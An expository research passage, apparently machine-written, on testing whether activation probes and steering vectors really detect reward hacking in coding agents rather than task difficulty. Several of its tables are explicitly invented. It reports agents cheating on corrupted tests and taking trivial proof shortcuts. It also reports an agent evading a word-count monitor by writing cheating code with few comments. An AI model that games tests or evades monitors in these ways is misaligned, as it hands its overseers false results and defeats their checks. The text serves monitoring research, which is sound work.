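| Towards "hard" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to 0.111) |
| Towards "easy" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to 0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to 0.167) |

If reasoning length had followed the probe's readings one for one, responses would have been 30% to 45% longer under the "hard" push than under the "easy" one. The measured difference was 0.1%, with an interval from about −9% to +12%. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%, so the push didn't damage the model.

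The changed readings show only that the push reached later layers. Each layer adds to the activations it receives, so the push would carry forward even if the model didn't respond to it. The null result makes it unlikely that this push has a large effect on reasoning length. The model could still use difficulty, because Ishraq and colleagues tested only one direction, at one layer and one dose, in one model, while their probe seems to use 20 to 50 directions.

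The two studies used different models, interventions and outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that steering along a difficulty direction can reduce failures, but that steering along a direction that predicts difficulty well may have no measurable effect on behaviour.

### How hard to push

Steering results are more convincing when the effect grows steadily with steering strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered a Llama model along a direction associated with what it calls derailing. At the strongest positive setting, the derailed responses asked several clarifying questions. As the steering strength α increased through −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, the share of responses that derailed was 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. The responses stayed fluent and on task. However, the typical activation vector at that layer had a length of 12.1, so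 the strongest pushes were about as large as the activations. The changes at ±3 are therefore better evidence about ordinary runs.

Steering a model strongly has side effects. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models towards various styles while they answered general knowledge questions. The smaller model's accuracy stayed within 5 to 10 points of its baseline for "concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive", but emotional and creative styles reduced accuracy far more. A comparison with asking for each style in the prompt suggested that most of the loss came from the steering itself.

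This side effect brings the confound back for the coding team. A push that makes the agent worse at coding makes every task harder for it, and harder tasks lead to more cheating. Almost any large enough push could therefore raise the cheating rate, whatever its direction represents. The team should measure the agent's success on ordinary tasks at every push size, and discount any rise in cheating that comes with a fall in success.

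Steering along random directions shows how much change to expect from the disturbance alone. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers refusal by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When it chose the plane at random, the behaviour of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, still changed erratically. The team therefore has to run the random-direction control on its own agent.

Two pushes of the same length may not disturb a model equally. If activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a push of 2 is half a standard deviation in the first case and four in the second. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, take this into account by measuring the size of a push as

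size = |α| × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. A team can match its random directions on this measure as well as on length. It could also make its control directions by shuffling the cheating labels within each task and recomputing the difference of averages. These directions would resemble the real one more closely than arbitrary vectors do.

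Steering sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the claim under test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which steering moved some concepts in the wrong direction, and in which spurious biases explained much of the effect on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the methods may be too simple for how a model represents some behaviours. Adding one fixed vector can't work well if the right change depends on the input. Before interpreting a null result, the team should check that the same method works on its agent for a behaviour already known to be steerable.

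### A double dissociation

The team needs to steer along both a cheating direction and a difficulty direction, and measure an outcome for each, to tell the two apart. It is looking for what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. For example, if one patient speaks fluently but understands little, and another understands well but can hardly speak, the two cases together are evidence that speaking and understanding depend on different processes.

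The team first builds the two directions by varying one property at a time:

1. For the cheating direction, it keeps the task fixed and subtracts the average activations of honest attempts from those of cheating attempts, using only activations from before the first suspicious action.
2. For the difficulty direction, it uses only honest attempts and subtracts the average for the standard version of each task from the average for the hard version.
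3. On new tasks, it checks that activity along the cheating direction differs between cheating and honest attempts but not between honest attempts at the two versions, and that the difficulty direction shows the reverse.

The experiment then adds each direction in separate runs and records how often the agent cheats. It also needs an outcome that reflects difficulty but can't reflect cheating, such as the number of tool calls the agent makes when the tests are locked and it has no other way to cheat.

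The numbers in this table are invented. Without steering, the agent cheats on 20% of attempts and makes 15 tool calls per locked task. Across 20 random steering directions of equal size, the cheating rate ranges from 17% to 23% and the number of tool calls per locked task from 14 to 16.

| What the cheating direction represents | After adding the cheating direction | After adding the difficulty direction |
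|---|---|---|
| Cheating, with no effect of difficulty on cheating | 45% cheating, 15 calls | 21% cheating, 22 calls |
| Difficulty under another name | 34% cheating, 21 calls | 35% cheating, 22 calls |
| Cheating, which difficulty also increases | 45% cheating, 15 calls | 35% cheating, 22 calls |
| Something the model does not use | 20% cheating, 15 calls | 35% cheating, 22 calls |

The top row shows the double dissociation. A team that steered only the cheating direction and recorded only cheating would see a rise in each of the first three rows and have nothing to compare it with. Measuring tool calls helps but isn't enough, because if cheating is easier to change than the number of calls, a weak push towards "hard" could raise cheating and leave the calls almost unchanged. Steering the difficulty direction shows how both outcomes respond when difficulty changes.

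Since there is good evidence that difficulty causes cheating, the team should expect the result in the third row even if its feature is genuine. The case for the feature is then that pushing along the cheating direction produces more cheating than pushing along the difficulty direction does, without any extra tool calls.

The test needs enough attempts for a finding of no change to be informative. With 200 independent attempts per condition and a cheating rate of 20%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of four percentage points. Observing no change would then rule out only true changes larger than about eight points.

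The closest published model for such a table is by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and found the sparse-autoencoder entry that best matched each value of these four concepts in two small models. They then steered each entry and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on every concept, summarised as

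selectivity = |change in the steered value| / Σ |change in values of the other concepts|

Before any steering, most entries predicted only one concept, but their average selectivity under steering ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each averages about half the size of the intended change.

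Mueller and colleagues steered each entry at five times its highest activation in the training data, which may have increased the spillover, and they measured probe readings rather than the text the models wrote. Still, the result shows that a feature can predict one property cleanly and change several when steered. The effects of steering two entries together were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so a lack of interaction between two features doesn't show that they control separate properties.

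### Directions for reward hacking

Meek and colleagues ran part of such a test on real cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests, which the agent could pass only by cheating. A language model labelled the sentences in which the agent moved towards cheating, and those in which it declined to cheat or accepted that its honest solution would fail. To get a direction for each kind of sentence, the researchers took its average activations and subtracted those of the other sentences in the same attempts. Because both directions came from comparisons within attempts, differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't produce them.

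The directions for hacking and declining had a cosine of 0.35, so they partly point the same way. Meek and colleagues suggest this is because both kinds of sentence tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, when the agent is under pressure to finish and has settled on what to do. A team that compared hacking sentences with everything else would include this shared part in its "hacking" direction. Making the agent more or less ready to act could then, alone, raise or lower activity along that direction.

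To remove the shared part, they scaled both directions to length 1 and subtracted one from the other:

u = (hack − decline) / |hack − decline|

The difference between two vectors of equal length is perpendicular to their sum, so u contains none of the component they share.

They also built a separate "approach to action" direction from reasoning that involved neither hacking nor declining. To do this, they compared tokens shortly before a tool call with tokens much earlier in the same stretch of reasoning. This direction had a cosine of 0.63 with the shared component, which supports their explanation. Its cosine with u was −0.24, so subtracting u still pushes the agent slightly towards finishing.

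The researchers then steered along u and measured cheating on the corrupted tasks and success on the original, solvable ones. They ran 60 attempts per condition on each set.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted an honest solution | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Subtract 2u | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtract 4u | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Subtract 8u | 0% | 77% | 70% |
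| Cap activity along u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Instructions against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |

A cap changes the activations only when they exceed a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, h·u − τ)u

Cheating almost disappeared and success on solvable tasks changed little, which is half of a double dissociation. However, with 60 attempts, the test could easily miss a drop of several points in success. None of the steering runs used a difficulty direction, the approach-to-action direction or a random direction, so some of the reduction in cheating could have come from the agent giving up and submitting its work sooner, before it found a hack. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses a similar design. It subtracts a reward-hacking direction and records fake completions and task success along with cheating.

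Another experiment by Meek and colleagues makes difficulty a less likely explanation for u. They had the model write short stories in which a character has to answer a question when honesty would have bad consequences. Averaged over six plots, the character lied in 27% of stories when the model was steered strongly away from hacking, 33% without steering and 56% when it was steered strongly towards hacking. The stories contain no tests to pass, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to lower the rate when steering one way and raise it when steering the other. The direction may represent trickery in general rather than cheating on tests.

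A vector can also work well without any clear meaning. The researchers trained one directly to make statements such as "I should not cheat here" more likely. At one strength, adding it reduced cheating to zero, and the agent solved 82% of the original tasks, more than without steering. The words that u promoted most included "trick" and "disguised", but those for the trained vector were mostly single digits.

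### When difficulty acts through the feature

Anthropic's "desperate" vector remains the best candidate for a feature that mediates the effect of difficulty. Anthropic used emotion probes again in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the findings, researchers asked the model to prove an unprovable inequality. The vector's activation rose steadily as attempts failed, then dropped sharply when the model settled on a trivial shortcut, setting the free variables to zero.

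The task was the same throughout, so its difficulty can't explain the rise. The growing number of failures within the attempt could explain it, and comparing attempts at the same task doesn't control for those failures. The earlier steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that adding the vector increases cheating, but not how much of difficulty's effect on cheating occurs through the vector.

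The coding team could measure this by capping its feature at the level it usually reaches on standard tasks, then running standard and hard versions with and without the cap. In these invented results, the cap removes most of the difference between them:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12% cheating | 20% cheating | 8 points | 1.67 |
| Cap on the feature | 11% cheating | 13% cheating | 2 points | 1.18 |
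| Cap on a random direction | 12% cheating | 19% cheating | 7 points | 1.58 |

The ratio matters because a cap that halved all cheating would also halve the difference, even if difficulty affected cheating without involving the feature at all. Here the ratio falls too, which suggests that much of the effect of difficulty passes through the feature. The team would also have to check that, when the tests are locked, the agent solves hard tasks equally often with and without the cap, since a cap that made those tasks easier would also reduce cheating.

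Results like these would show that the feature both follows difficulty, as the sceptic says, and contributes to cheating, as the team says. Adjusting statistically for difficulty would have hidden part of that contribution. The feature's name would still be open to dispute, because capping the feature can't show whether it represents desperation or, as Peiris argues, the situation of an agent running out of options.

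## What evidence each claim needs

After running these tests, a team still has to decide which claims the results support. The table below proposes a standard of evidence for the four claims a team might make about a feature, using cheating as the example. Other researchers might reasonably set some of the requirements differently.

For each test, the team first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as an AUROC 0.05 above chance. A 95% interval entirely above that level supports the claim, and one entirely below it rules the claim out. If the interval includes that level, the team can't make the claim yet.

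| Claim | Tests required | Result that supports it | Result that defeats it | Wording allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the outcome | Pooled AUROC on new problems, reported next to a question-only baseline | AUROC above chance by more than the smallest effect | AUROC above chance by less than that, or below chance | "The score predicts cheating on tasks like these" |
| It predicts the outcome beyond its rivals | Within-problem AUROC, repeated among attempts matched on rivals that vary between attempts. With one attempt per problem, the gain over a question-only baseline | AUROC or gain larger than the smallest effect | AUROC or gain smaller than that | "The score predicts cheating beyond task difficulty", naming only the rivals tested |
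| It tracks the property across settings | The same frozen probe on a reversed test set, on a new kind of task and under a new prompt | AUROC above chance by more than the smallest effect in every setting | AUROC below that level in any setting | "The score tracks cheating in the settings we tested" |
| The model uses it | Steering along the feature, a difficulty direction and random directions, with a separate outcome for difficulty | Cheating changes by more than the smallest effect and more than under random directions, while the difficulty outcome stays the same | Cheating hardly changes at a dose that steers other behaviour, or the difficulty outcome changes as it does under the difficulty direction | "Changing this direction changes how often the agent cheats, and not by making tasks harder" |

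### Reasons for the contestable choices

**Predicting without beating a baseline.** To make the weakest claim in the table, a team must report a question-only baseline but doesn't have to beat it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It grades claims about features on six levels, and even the lowest, that the activations encode a property, requires a predictor that uses the activations to beat a stated baseline that doesn't. The table leaves that requirement for the next claim because a score can be useful even if it contains nothing new. But a team that writes "the activations encode cheating" is making a stronger claim than "the score predicts cheating" and needs stronger evidence.

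Such slips in wording seem to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a psychological test needs evidence that it agrees with different measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and evidence that it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). In one of their examples, a test of social intelligence from the 1930s, three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

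Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as the minimum evidence of convergence. Discriminant validity is harder to establish because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from the other traits they measured. The table therefore allows the claim "beyond task difficulty" but not "beyond all confounders".

The coding team can apply the same idea by fitting a cheating probe and a difficulty probe on each of two unrelated collections of tasks, then using all four to score new attempts in which cheating and difficulty are unrelated. The two cheating probes should agree with each other more than either agrees with a difficulty probe, including the one fitted on the same collection. The comparison within a collection is needed because two measures can agree just because they share a method. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, children's ratings of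 their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while two different measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13.

In the table, failure on a reversed test set defeats the claim that a score tracks cheating, even for a mixed probe, which still detects some cheating among equally hard tasks. This is because readers of that claim will expect an honest attempt at a hard task to score lower than cheating on an easy one, and may accuse an honest agent if its attempt scores higher.

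**Checking the test set first.** In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give four criteria for tasks that test methods of analysing a model's written reasoning. The labels must be reliable, existing methods must not already solve the task on unfamiliar data, the task must be possible, and the data must be free of confounders that allow shortcuts.

One of their tasks is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. They cut its reasoning at many points, generated 50 continuations from each, and kept only the points where at least 45 had the same outcome. Since longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, they balanced the two labels within each 500-token band of length and for each prompt. Probes fitted on non-mathematical questions still had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths puzzles, so length and prompt can't explain much of the probes' success.

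The coding team could label its data in a similar way by restarting the agent many times from turn five and counting how often it goes on to cheat. This would measure the risk at that point instead of recording a single outcome. But if the team kept only the near-unanimous cases, as Ivanova and colleagues did, the test would be easier than real use because it would leave out the borderline cases.

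**Separating meaning from use.** The table follows a protocol from physics in testing what a feature tracks separately from whether the model uses it. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They required each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to pass up to three stages:

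1. An entry becomes a *candidate* if it predicts a physical property with an AUROC of at least 0.75.
2. It becomes *validated* if it still does so after they match events on other variables, such as total brightness and number of light pulses.
3. It becomes *causal* if changing it affects the network's output by more than a fixed minimum, and by at least two standard deviations more than changing similar entries does.

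One entry, for bright events with little noise, had an AUROC of 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. Removing it changed the error in the network's estimate of the neutrino's direction by only 0.03 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error, and removing the entry raised the predicted error by about a third. A team should therefore say which behaviour a feature affects, because a feature can affect one output much more than another.

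Another entry rose with brightness on average but failed the matching test. Removing it still increased the error in the direction estimate by 11 to 15 degrees, and so did large changes the other way. A direction can therefore have a large effect without representing the property it is named after, perhaps because changing it disrupts the network. A team with this result can report that the direction affects behaviour, but should not name it after the property.

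These researchers also trained four dictionaries from different random starting points. A version of the bright-event entry passed all the matching tests in three of the four, but a version of the noisy-event entry passed in only one. A team that picks its feature from a sparse autoencoder should also repeat the training from different starting points.

To claim that a predictor adds nothing useful, a study needs to set the smallest gain that matters in advance. Shi and Assunção decided that a change in AUROC of less than 0.02 would count as no gain. The intervals for all 18 versions of their predictor fell inside that range, so they could conclude that reading the run added nothing useful beyond issue difficulty and model identity. Bulut set no such limit, and so could report only that the main test had detected no gain. The right limit depends on the use. A gain of 0.02 may not matter to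 a small team but may be useful to a company that checks millions of transcripts.

### The cheating probe under this standard

All the numbers in this example are invented. The coding team writes a standard and a hard version of 100 new tasks and runs its agent ten times on each version. Each version counts as one problem, which gives 200 problems and 2,000 attempts. The agent cheats on 400 attempts, distributed like this:

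| Cheating attempts out of ten | Problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 |

Only 90 problems have mixed outcomes. The team uses its earlier probe unchanged and reads the score after turn five, before the agent has done anything suspicious on any attempt. The team has already decided that an AUROC must exceed chance by at least 0.05 to matter, and that steering must change the cheating rate by at least five percentage points.

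| Test | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) | Supports "predicts cheating" |
| Question-only baseline | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | For comparison |
| Within-problem AUROC | 0.68 (0.63 to 0.73) | Supports "beyond task difficulty" |
| The same, with equal numbers of failed tests | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.64) | Undecided |
| Reversed test set | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) | Defeats "tracks cheating across settings" |
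| Steering | Cheating rises from 20% to 33%, tool calls from 15 to 20 | Defeats "and not by making tasks harder" |

The pooled result is weak evidence about individual attempts. Of the 640,000 pairs of one cheating and one honest attempt, only 1,800 come from the same problem. A score based only on how often the agent cheated on each problem would reach 0.91, so difficulty could explain the whole 0.85. A ceiling that high is realistic, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated one of 0.945 for real agents on one collection of runs.

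The within-problem AUROC of 0.68 shows that the feature also responds to something that differs between attempts at the same problem. The sceptic suggests that this is how badly the attempt is going. When the team compares only attempts in which the agent has failed the same number of tests, the AUROC drops to 0.57. The interval is too wide to tell whether the feature adds anything to a count of failed tests.

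The reversed test set pairs cheating attempts at the standard version of a task with honest attempts at the hard version of the same task. It covers the 20 tasks that had some cheating attempts on the standard version. The honest attempt scores higher on the feature in 59% of pairs, so moving to a harder version raises the score more than cheating does.

For the steering test, the team steers the agent along the average difference in activations between cheating and honest attempts at the same problem, and runs 400 attempts per condition on other tasks. This raises the cheating rate to 33%, while random directions leave it between 17% and 23%, so the rise is real. But the same steering also raises the number of tool calls from 15 to 20 on tasks with locked tests, where the agent can't cheat. Steering along a direction fitted to difficulty has almost the same effects, with 34% cheating and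 21 tool calls.

The sceptic was mostly right. The feature seems to track how much trouble the agent is in, which depends on both the task and the attempt, and agents in trouble cheat more often. The team can call it a risk score but not a cheating feature. It could publish this sentence:

> Five turns into an attempt, the probe predicts whether the agent will cheat on new tasks of this kind (AUROC 0.85, compared with 0.81 from the task alone). At that point it also distinguishes cheating from honest attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.68, 95% interval 0.63 to 0.73), but it does not rank cheating on a standard task above honest work on a hard one.

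The team may now want to fit a better probe, for example on activations with each problem's average subtracted. It would need to test that probe on new tasks, because it has already used the results on these tasks to decide what to change.

The closest real probe, from Jiang and colleagues, scored 0.987 on the within-problem test, but a simple classifier that read the agent's final files instead of its activations scored 0.985. This supports the claim that the probe detects cheating and not just task difficulty, but it doesn't show that the probe finds anything invisible in the code. The evidence on new settings is mixed. The detectors kept AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on attempts whose prompts didn't permit shortcuts, but this probe scored only 0.634 in a new coding environment. Another probe on the same model that combined the token scores differently scored 0.917 there.

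### What a report should contain

A reader can't apply the table to someone else's feature without certain details, and papers often leave some of them out:

- **The definition of the bad outcome.** When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on cheating that succeeded, the detectors did badly at ranking attempts to cheat, with within-problem AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 on tasks with editable tests. *Countdown-Code* warns that code which passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake, so that pattern alone shouldn't count as cheating.
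- **The number of attempts per problem, and the number of problems with mixed outcomes.** Jiang and colleagues' within-problem AUROC covers 239 of their 315 test problems. The coding team's covers 90 of 200, and none of the ten problems on which the agent always cheated.
- **Which model made each attempt.** Shi and Assunção compared attempts by seven models at the same software issue. Knowing only which model made each attempt gave a within-issue AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the runs reached about 0.61.
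- **The rules fixed in advance, including the smallest effect of interest.** These should also say how much data each test needs. Bulut dropped one planned analysis because the test data contained only four relevant events.
- **Whether the probe and its threshold stayed frozen.** If the team refitted either of them for a new setting, it should give both the frozen and the refitted results.
- **Intervals from resampling whole problems.** In the worked example, the two versions of a task should stay together too, because they share most of their content.
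- **How problems count towards the average.** The team should say whether its within-problem AUROC gives equal weight to problems or to pairs.
- **False alarms on hard but honest work.** Suppose the team sets a threshold that flags 5% of honest attempts. In the example, this could mean 14 of 945 honest attempts at standard problems (1.5%) and 66 of 655 at hard ones (10%). The overall figure hides the difference.

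### The cost of the standard

A team needs to run only the tests that its claim requires. If it claims only to predict cheating, it can stop after the question-only baseline, which needs no new attempts. Running an agent ten times on each problem takes ten times as much compute as running it once, and steering with 20 random directions adds thousands of attempts. A team that wants to claim more can start with the tests that take the least compute and drop a claim as soon as it fails one.

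A within-problem test also takes modest compute compared with training. When Jiang and colleagues used their score as a penalty, one training run took 120 steps with eight attempts each, or 960 attempts. The coding team's within-problem test used about as many attempts as two such runs.

The objection is stronger when cheating is rare. If the agent cheated on 2% of attempts at every problem, the team would need about 8,700 attempts, in batches of 50 per problem, to measure the within-problem AUROC as precisely as it did with 2,000. The team could instead use prompts that tempt the agent to cheat, but its claim would then cover only those prompts. If it can do neither, it should make the weaker claim.

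### When a monitor need only work

A more basic objection is that a monitor only has to catch cheating, even if it does so for the wrong reason. Joshi and colleagues discuss a general version of this view, which judges interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. They reply that success on such a task is informative only if whatever produces it also holds in the real setting.

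The neutrino study offers some support for the practical view. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues wanted to select the 20% of events with the most accurate direction estimates. Choosing the brightest events gave a median error of 20.2 degrees, while choosing those with the lowest predicted error gave 3.2 degrees. The prediction used information from all the activations, most of which had not been named. The validated bright-event entry was a poor selector by itself because it was active on only about 14% of events.

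The objection is right when a team has tested the monitor on the data it will process in use, for the action it will trigger. Suppose the coding team only wants to decide which transcripts a person should read. With the threshold above, the probe might flag 252 attempts, of which 172 (68%) involve cheating, compared with 20% of transcripts chosen at random. If the question-only baseline's top 252 included 140 cheating attempts, the probe would find 32 more for the same amount of reading. The team doesn't need to know whether the probe detects cheating or trouble, because a person checks every flagged transcript.

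Testing whether a failure predictor is useful for triggering an action requires measuring what the action achieves, as well as the AUROC. Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure, compared with other uses of the same number of attempts. They cite an existing system in which restarting the runs flagged by a failure predictor raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

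Evidence that the probe works on one dataset doesn't show that it will be useful on different data. Suppose a customer gives the agent only hard tasks, on which it cheats 5% of the time, and automatically rejects any flagged work. If the probe's error rates on hard tasks stay the same, so that it catches 47% of cheating and flags 10% of honest attempts, then 1,000 attempts will produce about 24 correct flags and 95 false ones. About four in five rejected attempts would be honest.

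Training on a monitor's score can also break the monitor. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word counts as a training penalty, its AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps. The agent had learned to cheat in code with few comments, which the detector missed, and cheating rose again, to 46% of passing solutions. Their activation probe, which wasn't used in training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

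A team can catch both problems by labelling fresh attempts for each customer and throughout training, even if it doesn't know what its monitor detects. If it can't label fresh attempts this way, it needs evidence that the score tracks cheating across settings before it relies on the monitor.
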